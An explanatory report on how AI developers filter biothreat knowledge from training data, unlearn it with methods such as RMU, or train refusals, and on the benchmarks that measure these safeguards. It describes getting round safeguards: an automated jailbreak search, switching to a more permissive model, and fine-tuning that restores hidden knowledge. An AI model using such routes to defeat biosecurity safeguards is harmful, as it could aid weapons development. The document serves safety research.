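# Filtering and unlearning of biothreat knowledge: how AI developers differ and what the differences mean

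## What does it mean to remove hazardous knowledge from a language model?

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, which include a lot of biology from textbooks, journal articles, laboratory manuals and forum threads about failed experiments. Nearly all of it is useful to students, physicians and researchers, but a small part concerns dangerous pathogens and could help someone make a biological weapon. Some AI developers remove that part from the text before they train a model, or try to erase the knowledge from the finished model. Others leave the knowledge in place and train the model to decline dangerous requests, and some publish nothing about their approach.

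These measures act at different times and leave a model in different states. As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model that gives no useful help with backgammon.

### How a model acquires knowledge

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine what continuation it predicts for a given text. The weights start out random, so its first predictions are random too. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a program feeds the model a passage, compares the predicted next token (a fragment of text) with the real one, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this step across billions of tokens. If the text includes backgammon rulebooks and match commentary, predicting it well requires weights that encode the rules, the usual openings and the odds of the dice. This knowledge is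 spread across weights that also serve other subjects, rather than listed in a separate file, which is one reason it is difficult to remove afterwards.

Most developers add a second training stage on a smaller selection of text, with a higher share of high-quality and specialised documents. They also reset the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained research models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens, then on another 50 billion in this second stage, which they call annealing and others call midtraining. Scientific text is often concentrated in this stage, so a developer who filters only the first collection may still teach the model hazardous knowledge in the second.

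Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a person or another model grades them, and training makes answers with high grades more likely. The model's way of responding to users, including its refusal of certain requests, comes mostly from post-training.

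Who holds the finished weights matters as much as how they were produced. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can monitor what users ask and block what the model returns. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot supervise or recall the copies, and a user with modest computing power can train a copy further. Further training intended to restore removed knowledge or strip out safeguards is called adversarial fine-tuning.

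### Filtering, unlearning and refusal

With pretraining data filtering, a developer who wants a model not to know backgammon deletes documents about the game before training starts. The model may still suggest an opening move if asked, but the move is a guess, and rewording the question can't extract knowledge the model never learned. It is hard to decide which documents to delete. If a chapter on probability uses backgammon dice as its running example, deleting it removes some of what the model would learn about probability, while keeping it lets some backgammon through. Biology has the same problem on a larger scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, says in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) that knowledge about pathogens which supports vaccine development can also help someone modify a pathogen. It adds that a model may infer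 some of the deleted material from the harmless material that remains.

Unlearning starts from a finished model that already plays backgammon well. The developer trains it further to make it worse at backgammon while changing its other abilities as little as possible. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, aim for their method to reduce the model's knowledge to a novice's level. Unlearning avoids a second pretraining run, and unlike refusal, it should leave the model without the knowledge even if a user tricks it into cooperating. But the knowledge may not really be gone. The Frontier Model Forum warns that modest effort, such as fine-tuning on a small dataset, may reverse unlearning.

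Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model. The model could still name the best reply to an opening roll, but post-training has taught it to decline. Reflection, which developed the open-weight model Beam, describes a typical procedure in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). One model receives Reflection's safety policy along with a request and drafts several answers, and a second model discards drafts that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. Reflection trains on the remaining drafts, then adds a round of reinforcement learning that rewards refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones. These two goals conflict. During reinforcement learning, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms while answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage of training reversed about half of the rise in refusals and most of the fall in answers.

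Many developers of closed models add classifiers, separate programs that read the user's request or the model's answer and block anything on a forbidden subject. Classifiers don't change the model's weights, so a developer can tighten or loosen them overnight. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reports a rise of almost 30% in how often Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused dangerous biology prompts within three months, because Google had added refusals at the server level. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a classifier.

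The filtered, unlearned and refusing models can all score zero on a backgammon quiz. The score alone does not show whether a model lacks the knowledge, as the first two do, or refuses to answer.

### Why researchers test proxies

To check whether removal worked, a developer needs questions on the removed subject. Anyone could write these for backgammon, but a public list of good questions and correct answers about biological weapons would itself give readers some of the instructions for making them. Li and colleagues therefore collected questions, roughly at the level of expert virology, on knowledge that leads to, is closely related to, or forms part of the dangerous knowledge. The backgammon equivalent would be a quiz on dice odds, board notation and related race games, assuming that someone who fails all of it cannot play well either. Researchers call the biological version biothreat proxy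 knowledge, meaning dual-use biology that they test in place of truly dangerous information.

The assumption has some support. While assembling their test, Li and colleagues withdrew 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and kept them as a private set. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This evidence is limited to two models from 2023 and a single unlearning method, and the private questions were written through the same process as the public ones.

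Low proxy scores are also more informative than high ones. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with misuse, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working sequence of steps.

### The biology tests

WMDP-Bio, the biology part of Li and colleagues' benchmark, is the public test that researchers use most often to study filtering and unlearning. It consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology, viral vectors and the history of bioweapons. Li and colleagues list 1,520 biology questions, but the version in use has 1,273, the number given in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Random guessing scores 25%, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so they built two stricter versions. One keeps the 868 questions that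 other models could not guess from the answer options alone. The other keeps 1,076 questions and has the model rate each answer without seeing the others.

SecureBio wrote the other five tests. Its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical virology, especially troubleshooting experiments, and many of its questions include images. It excludes general laboratory methods and openly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has the same design but focuses on the human pathogens that biosecurity experts consider most open to misuse. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers routine methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, so it can be used to check whether a safeguard has damaged a model's knowledge of ordinary biology.

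Each question in VCT, HPCT and MBCT offers four to ten statements, and the model earns credit only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. A model that had a 50% chance of selecting each statement would get about 6% of four-statement questions right and 0.1% of ten-statement questions. In World-Class Biology (WCB), the model instead writes a free-text answer to a research problem that few specialists could solve, and graders compare the answer with an expert's list of required points and disqualifying errors.

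*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) instead measures only whether a model refuses or answers prompts, which were written by 15 specialists and sorted by risk. The 249 most dangerous prompts cover topics that Marshall and colleagues want developers to exclude from training data and models to refuse for general users. Another 149 concern dual-use research that a developer might open to verified scientists, and 144 are harmless, though some are deliberately borderline. SecureBio describes the benchmark as "designed to inform pre-training data exclusion and refusal policies", so a developer can use the same taxonomy to decide what to filter and what to refuse. The benchmark does not yet grade the quality of answers, which SecureBio lists as future work, so a filtered model that answered a dangerous prompt with nonsense would count as failing to refuse.

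The table gives each test's size, its chance level and a human score for comparison. The figures for SecureBio's knowledge tests come mainly from the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The earlier VCT figure for experts comes from Ho and Berg (2025), *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The WMDP figure comes from AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* and combines biology with the benchmark's other subjects.

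| Test | Size | Chance level | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 1,273 questions | 25% | Experts: about 60% on WMDP |
| VCT, earlier release | 322 questions | About 6% at most | Virologists: 22.1% |
| VCT-V2 (July 2026) | 279 questions, 107 of them text-only | About 6% at most | Experts: 21.1% on the text-only part |
| HPCT | 100 questions | About 6% at most | Median expert: below 31% |
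| MBCT | 200 questions | About 6% at most | Median expert: below 33% |
| WCB | 96 questions | Near zero | Mean PhD biologist: below 14% |
| BioTIER | 542 prompts | Does not apply | Does not apply |

On HPCT and MBCT, the experts answered only questions matched to their own fields, while a model answers all of them. A model that beats the human reference score has therefore outscored specialists on written questions across several fields, which is impressive but doesn't show that it can match one of them in the lab.

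Refusals make the models' scores harder to compare. Reflection counted a refused question on VCT, HPCT or MBCT as a wrong answer, so a model that refuses often can score low even if it knows the answers. The usual remedy is a refusal-corrected score, which measures accuracy only on the questions a model agreed to answer. If a model refuses most questions, however, this score depends on the few it answered, which may be easier or harder than the rest. When SecureBio assessed a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it noted that an older model, Claude Opus 4, had refused more than 90% of HPCT.

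### What a written test cannot show

A high score on a written test is little evidence that someone can do laboratory work. Ho and Berg point out that written questions barely test the manual skill that people acquire only by doing experiments, and do not test whether someone has access to equipment, materials and a place to work unnoticed. They still see reason for concern, because virologists do not rank manual skill far above other obstacles and many people already have access to a laboratory.

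Direct evidence is limited. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which 153 participants attempted laboratory tasks related to virology. Access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete the tasks, though it brought modest gains on intermediate steps. Marshall and colleagues point out that so many participants failed in both groups that the trial had limited power to detect a difference. The models it tested are also now more than a year old. For tasks done at a computer, by contrast, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Written tests are probably a fairly good guide to how much a model helps with computer tasks, but they are much weaker evidence of how much it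 helps with laboratory work.

### Why differences between developers matter

Removing hazardous knowledge from a language model can leave its general ability almost unchanged, so models of equal general ability are not necessarily equally dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues trained models of identical design on filtered and unfiltered text. The two kinds performed about equally on general knowledge and common-sense reasoning, but the filtered models did markedly worse on biology questions used as a proxy for biothreat knowledge, and scored at chance on the version of WMDP-Bio that hides the answer options. These were small research models, but they show that two models can perform about equally on general tests when only one of them has learned the dangerous subject.

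A person with bad intentions can also take a question to another model when one refuses it, which Marshall and colleagues call "safeguard arbitrage." SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones in capability by only about four months, and concludes that even the strictest safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are free to download. How far that conclusion holds depends on whether the permissive models learned the hazardous biology in pretraining. An open-weight model that did, and that refuses almost nothing, is a more serious concern than one whose developer filtered the biology out, provided it is not restored later.

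## How does filtering the pretraining data work, and how much does it remove?

A developer who filters pretraining data has to decide whether to keep or delete each of several hundred million documents. That is too much text for people to read, and running a large language model over all of it would be very expensive. Developers therefore rely on cheap automatic filters, which delete some harmless biology and miss some hazardous biology. How much knowledge a filter removes depends on how often it makes each of these mistakes, and on whether the model gets the same knowledge in another way.

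### A keyword search and a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues are among the few who have described every step of their filtering pipeline, which they built for *Deep Ignorance*. The team came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In 2026 they published a shorter account of the pipeline at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

The first stage is a keyword search. O'Brien and colleagues built a list of suspicious terms from 15,231 of the 24,453 scientific papers collected for WMDP-Bio as examples of biothreat proxy knowledge. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text, then checked that each one was relevant to biological risk on its own. The researchers kept a term only if proxy papers accounted for at least 40% of its appearances in their collection of biology papers. The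 final list has 6,178 terms, and many are everyday scientific vocabulary, such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

A document with fewer than two of these terms goes straight into the training data. More than 90% of documents pass this step. The search runs on ordinary processors rather than the expensive chips that training requires.

The second stage is a classifier, here a small language model called ModernBERT-Large, which estimates the probability that each remaining document contains proxy knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues trained it on 198,184 labelled documents. The expert-labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so a classifier trained on them alone might have missed the same knowledge in a lecture or a news story. The researchers therefore had a language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and added web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled.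 The classifier processes a long document in chunks and rejects the whole document if any chunk scores above a chosen threshold.

The strong filter built by O'Brien and colleagues skips the classifier and deletes every document with two or more listed terms. It removes 8.42% of the pretraining documents (about 34.5 million of 410 million) and 9.36% of the documents in annealing, the second and smaller training stage. Their weak filter treats the pretraining documents the same way but uses the classifier in annealing, where it removes 4.96% of documents. They replaced those documents with others that contained listed terms but had passed the classifier, to keep the share of science in the data about the same.

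Most of what the strong filter deletes is probably harmless. In a test on labelled papers, the keyword search caught 98% of the papers that contained proxy knowledge (its recall), but only 58% of the papers it caught contained any (its precision). Precision fell to 44% when the researchers added web pages to the test, and it is probably even lower in real training data, where proxy documents are much rarer. O'Brien and colleagues also built a very lenient filter, which deletes a flagged document only if the classifier rates some part of it as more likely than not to be hazardous. It removes 0.94% of the pretraining documents, about a ninth of those the keyword search flags.

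Filtering takes little computation compared with training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the computation for one training run as 8.32 × the number of weights × the number of tokens, or 8.32 × 6.86 billion × 550 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building the two-stage filter and applying it to all the data took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% as much. About half of this went on rewriting papers to train the classifier, which a developer has to do only once. Applying the classifier only to the annealing data lowers the total to 0.61%. The percentage should be smaller for larger models, because the computation needed for filtering depends on the amount of text and not on the size of the model trained on it.

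### What the filtered models lost

O'Brien and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch on each version of the data, repeating a little text to make up for what the filters had removed. The table shows the models' scores on the two stricter versions of WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%. It also shows their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and their average across MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension.

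| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | WMDP-Bio, options shown | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
| Keywords (strong filter) | Keywords | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| Keywords (weak filter) | Keywords and classifier | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| Keywords and classifier | Keywords and classifier | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
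| Keywords and classifier | Keywords | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

Every filtered model scores within two percentage points of chance when the answer options are hidden. When the options are shown, the filtered models score 9 to 12 points above chance, compared with 18 points for the unfiltered model.

Some of the remaining score probably reflects skill at multiple-choice tests rather than knowledge of biology. The filtered models still scored 49% and 57% on the 405 guessable questions that the stricter multiple-choice version leaves out. O'Brien and colleagues also tested whether the filters had removed so many exam-style documents that the models handled the format poorly. They further trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on 98,764 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points on WMDP-Bio, and the gap between them hardly changed.

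Filtering barely changed the general scores. The model trained on weakly filtered data scored 1.8 points higher on average than the unfiltered one, but nearly all of that gain came from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The paper gives two LAMBADA scores for the unfiltered model that differ by almost five points, so the gain is more likely noise than a benefit of filtering. The researchers claim no net loss of ability outside biology, so filtering may have caused some loss within biology.

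The WMDP-Bio results have a more serious limitation. The keyword list and the classifier were built partly from the papers that experts used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, so the filter was unusually well matched to the test. A developer who wants to remove truly dangerous knowledge may not have such a complete set of examples, and a filter built from a partial set could score well on the topics it covers but miss others.

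### Anthropic's experiment

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and one on filtered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models in a pair had the same number of training examples.

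Their headline result is a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, which is only 2.9 percentage points. Since guessing alone scores 25%, however, the unfiltered model had only 8.7 points of real knowledge to lose:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

The arithmetic is correct, and correcting for chance is reasonable. Each score has a margin of ±0.4 points, so the true reduction could plausibly be between about 28% and 39%. Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on MMLU, on ordinary chemistry and biology questions, or in how well the model predicted prose and code. The mathematics results were noisier, and filtering helped at some thresholds but hurt at others.

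On the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter had a somewhat larger effect. Their model's accuracy on the full WMDP-Bio test fell from 52.79% to 39.91%, a loss of 46% of the score above chance. This doesn't show that their filter was better, because Chen and colleagues covered several kinds of weapon, used a different classifier and tested a model that did poorly on the subject even without filtering. Chen and colleagues describe the model's size only as "medium" and do not give the share of documents they removed, so readers cannot tell how much text Anthropic removed to get its 33% reduction.

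Anthropic's experiment is more informative about how hard it is to choose a classifier. Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer WMDP questions to produce harmful examples and ordinary science questions to produce harmless ones. They compared classifiers on this set by F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a definition of harmful content, scored highest at 0.96, but it was too expensive to run on the whole collection. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained for the task scored 0.94.

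Chen and colleagues tried a two-step filter, in which a small model scanned every document and a large one double-checked those it flagged. It failed, because models trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which they had compared the classifiers. They also suggest that a short written definition may not capture what makes a document harmful as well as labelled examples do. They ended up using the small classifier alone. A developer who reports only its classifier's accuracy has therefore not shown that its filter works. The convincing test is to train a model on the filtered data and measure what it knows.

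### Strict and loose thresholds

A classifier scores each document, and the developer deletes those that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold makes the filter stricter, so it catches more hazardous documents, including ones that mention the subject only in passing, but also deletes more harmless ones. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a very strict threshold of 0.0105, which deletes a flagged document if the classifier gives even a 1% probability that part of it is hazardous. Raising the threshold to 0.5 cut the share of annealing documents removed from 4.96% to 2.02%. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic chose 0.939, but the two classifiers' scores are not on the same scale, so the higher threshold does not mean that Anthropic's filter was looser.

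Overly strict filtering first harms a model's performance in the subjects closest to the target. When Chen and colleagues made their filter too strict, the model got worse mainly at ordinary chemistry and biology, while its performance in distant subjects such as prose and code changed little. A strict threshold is therefore a bigger drawback for a developer who expects many biologists among its users than for one whose users mostly write software.

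A strict threshold can still be a good choice for a large model. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) varied how much text they removed, up to half of the training data. The strictest filters hurt performance on every subject, but they gave larger models a better balance between losing unwanted knowledge and keeping the rest. Rathi and Radford explain that a very strict filter removes nearly all of the unwanted text but only part of everything else, and a large model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains.

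### Filtering tokens instead of documents

If a probability chapter uses backgammon examples, a document filter must keep or delete the whole chapter, whereas a token filter can remove just the sentences about backgammon.

Rathi and Radford tested this on medicine rather than biothreat knowledge, because they could not afford models large enough to show measurable dangerous abilities. They aimed to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology. The boundary between the two is hard to draw, much like the one between hazardous and ordinary biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and tried two ways of filtering. In the first, the medical tokens stay in the text as context, but the model is not trained to predict them. In the second, a blank placeholder replaces each medical token.

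Rathi and Radford first needed labels for individual tokens, and people almost never label text that finely by hand. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They picked out about 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with some medical activity, to capture whole phrases instead of single keywords. Running this process on an entire training collection would have taken too much computation, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier with 224 million weights.

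At every level of strictness Rathi and Radford compared, token filtering did less damage to biology knowledge than document filtering for the same loss of medical knowledge. The difference grew with model size. To measure it, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. At the largest model size, an unfiltered model needed about 30 times less training computation to match a model trained on filtered documents, and more than 7,000 times less to match one trained with medical tokens replaced by placeholders. Both factors were smaller in smaller models.

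The figure of 7,000 measures how well a model predicts medical text, which is what the filter interferes with, and gives little direct evidence of whether the model can answer a medical question. Rathi and Radford therefore also gave their largest models two sets of medical exam questions. Models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on both. They showed no noticeable loss in other sciences or the humanities, though the token-filtered models did slightly worse in biology. Their written answers to common health questions also got much worse, though the paper gives the fall in correctness as a factor of 10 in one place and up to 20 in another. Document filtering had a weaker effect on these answers.

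Some researchers worry that a filtered model will be harder to control, because it can't recognise the subjects it is supposed to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to decline health questions and answer ordinary ones. Models trained with placeholders declined new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, and they did not noticeably start refusing ordinary questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think that token-filtered models learn to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is enough for a general refusal but not for finer distinctions. Filtered models were worse than the unfiltered one at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for two filtered subjects.

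### Where filters leak

Harmful text gets past a filter most directly when the filter mislabels it. Rathi and Radford randomly corrupted some of their classifier's decisions and trained models on the resulting data. When the classifier was already fairly accurate, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Their best classifier still disagreed with the reference labels on 11% of tokens. They found that a developer with a poor classifier can compensate by making it very strict and training a larger model, though the stricter classifier also removes more harmless text.

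A model can learn more from short fragments than their share of the data would suggest. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English web pages, picked up some basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. A filter that looks for documents mainly about a dangerous subject could miss such fragments. An English keyword list could similarly miss dangerous text in other languages. O'Brien and colleagues trained on an English-language collection, so their results do not show how well an English list would work on the multilingual data that commercial developers use.

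Biothreat knowledge can also enter a model in later training stages. Academic papers and encyclopedia articles made up 30% of the tokens in the annealing data, which O'Brien and colleagues used in the second stage. All the filtered models in the table had some filtering in both stages, so the comparison does not show how much knowledge an unfiltered second stage would have restored. Post-training data can also bring the knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models as assistants, but they did train two of them on extra multiple-choice questions, after running the keyword filter over the questions. A commercial developer would need to filter every dataset it adds later, including those it buys from contractors.

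Text written by other language models is harder to filter. If a developer carefully filters its pretraining data, then buys or generates millions of practice answers from another company's unfiltered model, some of those answers may contain the knowledge that the filter removed. The developer can filter the answers too, but a classifier that reads one at a time could miss knowledge spread thinly across many of them.

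The evidence for this leak is indirect. Rathi and Radford cite Lee and colleagues (2025), who trained new models to imitate one from which they had removed some knowledge. The new models performed like models trained only on harmless data. This suggests that a model trained by imitation might also acquire knowledge that the original model has, but the experiment did not test this for biology. O'Brien and colleagues unintentionally came closer to testing it when they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with false information and added the results to the annealing data. They hoped to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further, but the models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the text helped the models exploit patterns in the test rather than teaching them true facts. Biology text from another model can therefore change a filtered model's score, but the experiment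 did not measure how much real knowledge such text passes on.

Even a perfect filter would not block all access to hazardous information. A filtered model can still use a hazardous document that a user supplies, and further training on biology text can restore some of the missing knowledge, though O'Brien and colleagues found that this happens more slowly than in models with safeguards added after training.

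### From small models to frontier models

All of these experiments used models far smaller and weaker than the ones companies sell. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and it finished at 52.79%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a slightly larger open-weight model from Meta, scored 72.43% on the same questions. O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining runs cost $476,000 in total. Rathi and Radford's paper is the strongest scaling evidence from 2026 considered here, but its upward trend covers only models below 2 billion weights. Their largest model was about a quarter of the size of O'Brien and colleagues', and they call for studies beyond 7 billion weights.

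Commercial developers' experience could help fill this gap, but they have published little of it. Kyle O'Brien has said that the positive results from his team and Anthropic are hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. These results conflict only if OpenAI removed a comparable share of hazardous text and measured the effect with a comparable test. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several frontier developers, including OpenAI, had mentioned filtering without giving precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much they removed or how they judged success. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether a disappointing result means that filtering fails in large models or comes from a loose threshold, an unfiltered later stage or an insensitive test.

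Maini and colleagues (2025) filtered toxic and generally harmful text, and their models were sometimes easier to trick into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on those models and also found little benefit from filtering. They hypothesise that a model can learn general tendencies, such as rudeness or willingness to comply with a bad request, from almost any text, whereas technical facts are precise and come from a small number of documents. If they are right, filtering is better suited to biothreat knowledge than to most other safety problems.

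Filtering may also work less well on larger models, and tests on small models cannot show this. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit of filtering could grow with model size up to some point and then shrink, because a capable enough model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that the filter misses, or from a few examples in a user's prompt. They think filtering would still help in that case. The model would have to work out a dangerous answer step by step, and its long reasoning would give a monitoring classifier more chances to detect what the user is after, though only if the model is closed.

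## How does unlearning work after a model has been trained?

A developer that finds hazardous knowledge in a model it has already trained can either filter the data and repeat pretraining or use unlearning, which is cheaper.

Researchers first took up unlearning because of privacy law. A company that has to delete someone's records may also want to remove the records' influence from a model it trained on them. The company knows exactly which records to remove, and it aims for the model it would have had without them. But nobody has a complete list of the documents from which a model learned about dangerous pathogens, so a developer who wants to remove that knowledge has to work from a sample and hope the effect extends to what the sample doesn't cover.

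Li and colleagues published their WMDP questions in 2024 partly so that researchers could measure this effect. They also published Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method that researchers still use as the standard comparison for new ones.

### How RMU works

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. The activations encode information about the text so far. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations for hazardous text and normal ones for everything else.

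The developer supplies two collections of text. The forget set stands for the knowledge to remove. For biology, Li and colleagues used the scientific papers behind the WMDP-Bio questions, but not the questions themselves. The retain set stands for everything the model should keep, and they used Wikipedia articles. The developer also keeps an unaltered copy of the model for reference, and picks a random direction, u, which stays fixed throughout. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

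loss = average over hazardous tokens of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over ordinary tokens of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

Here h(t) is the altered model's activations for token t at one chosen layer, h₀(t) is the original model's activations at that layer, and ‖ ‖² is squared distance. The first term shrinks as the activations for hazardous text approach a single point, c·u, whatever the text is about. The second term shrinks as the activations for ordinary text approach their original values. The number c sets how far the target point is from the origin, and α sets how much weight the developer gives to preserving the activations for ordinary text.

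The direction is random because it turned out not to matter. An earlier version of the method pushed the activations in a direction meant to resemble a novice's understanding. Li and colleagues then found that the method worked because it made the activations much larger than usual, and later layers cannot process such large activations properly.

RMU needs very little computation. It changes weights in only three layers, and Li and colleagues tried between 150 and 500 updates. They applied it to three open-weight models, with these results:

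| Model | WMDP-Bio | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, college biology | MMLU, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% | 68.1% → 63.2% | 52.4% → 25.9% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 72.6% → 70.6% | 88.9% → 84.0% | 57.2% → 22.3% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 68.2% → 67.1% | 82.6% → 81.3% | 50.0% → 34.3% |

The models lost between 82% and 89% of their score above chance on WMDP-Bio, but only one or two points on MMLU as a whole. Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. The most effective of them lowered the WMDP-Bio score only to 43.8%, and it lowered the MMLU score by seven points.

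However, the MMLU average doesn't show a serious loss in virology. MMLU's virology questions are introductory, and a medical student should be able to answer them, yet two of the three models fell to about chance. Wikipedia articles on varied subjects give the training process little information about where ordinary virology ends and hazardous virology begins. Li and colleagues had collected general biology papers that could have marked the boundary, but RMU worked better with a retain set that differed from the forget set, because similar text tended to reteach the model what it was supposed to lose.

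The same thing happened with harmless subjects. When Li and colleagues removed international and professional law from Zephyr-7B, its score on jurisprudence, which they wanted to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%. Removing economics did less damage and lowered the econometrics score by about four points. They did not try to remove hazardous chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model.

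### Hidden or removed?

A model that scores near chance no longer produces the right answers, but its weights may still contain the knowledge. If RMU had made a model useless at backgammon, the rules and opening moves might still be encoded in the layers it didn't change, with only garbled activations preventing the model from using them.

Li and colleagues looked for hidden knowledge in two ways. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to pick the correct answer from the unlearned model's activations, and at every layer it did only slightly better than guessing. They also ran an automated search for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to answer a forbidden question. The search succeeded against the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, while the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. This is encouraging, though the search covered just one biology question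 and one cybersecurity question. Li and colleagues concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. Further training on cybersecurity text also restored the model's score in that subject.

The gibberish is a reason to doubt that RMU makes a model ignorant of a subject, because a model that had never read about the subject would probably give a fluent, wrong answer. The test scores also suggest something other than ignorance. The strongly filtered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained still scored about 40% on the full WMDP-Bio test, helped by its guessable questions, while the RMU models scored 31% to 34%. The RMU models seem to have lost the ability to make sensible guesses about the subject as well as the knowledge, which looks more like disruption than ignorance. The comparison is rough, because the models differ in size and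 training.

Chance is therefore the wrong target for a developer to aim at. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports a check of 128 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, of which 20 turned out to test harmless knowledge, such as how to compress a file. A model that started at 58%, lost everything dangerous and kept everything harmless would score

(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) ÷ 128 ≈ 30%

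A lower score from that model would suggest that unlearning had damaged harmless knowledge too.

A model can pass an unlearning test with all its knowledge intact. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) describes a program that redirects the activations of Zephyr-7B while the model runs. Accuracy on the cybersecurity part of WMDP fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, slightly below the 28.2% that Li and colleagues reached on the same model with RMU, and MMLU fell by less than a point. The method doesn't change the weights, so anyone with a copy of them could run the original model without the redirection. A WMDP score alone doesn't show whether a method has changed the weights.

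Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give the most careful demonstration in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and an otherwise identical one on English alone. The English-only model represents perfect removal of Korean, because it never learned any. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically and the bilingual model's answers no longer showed any knowledge of Korean.

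Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean text. The bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it, so its weights must have kept something useful about Korean that did not show in its predictions. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the English-only model, and this copy learned Korean about as slowly as the original. An arithmetic experiment, with multiplication and division in place of Korean, gave the same pattern. A regulator who can only put questions to a model could not distinguish the two copies.

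Li and colleagues designed RMU for closed models, whose developers can apply it just before release and keep the weights private. Knowledge that remains hidden in the model is then a problem only if a prompt can elicit it. It is a much bigger weakness in an open-weight model, because an attacker can try to recover it with further training.

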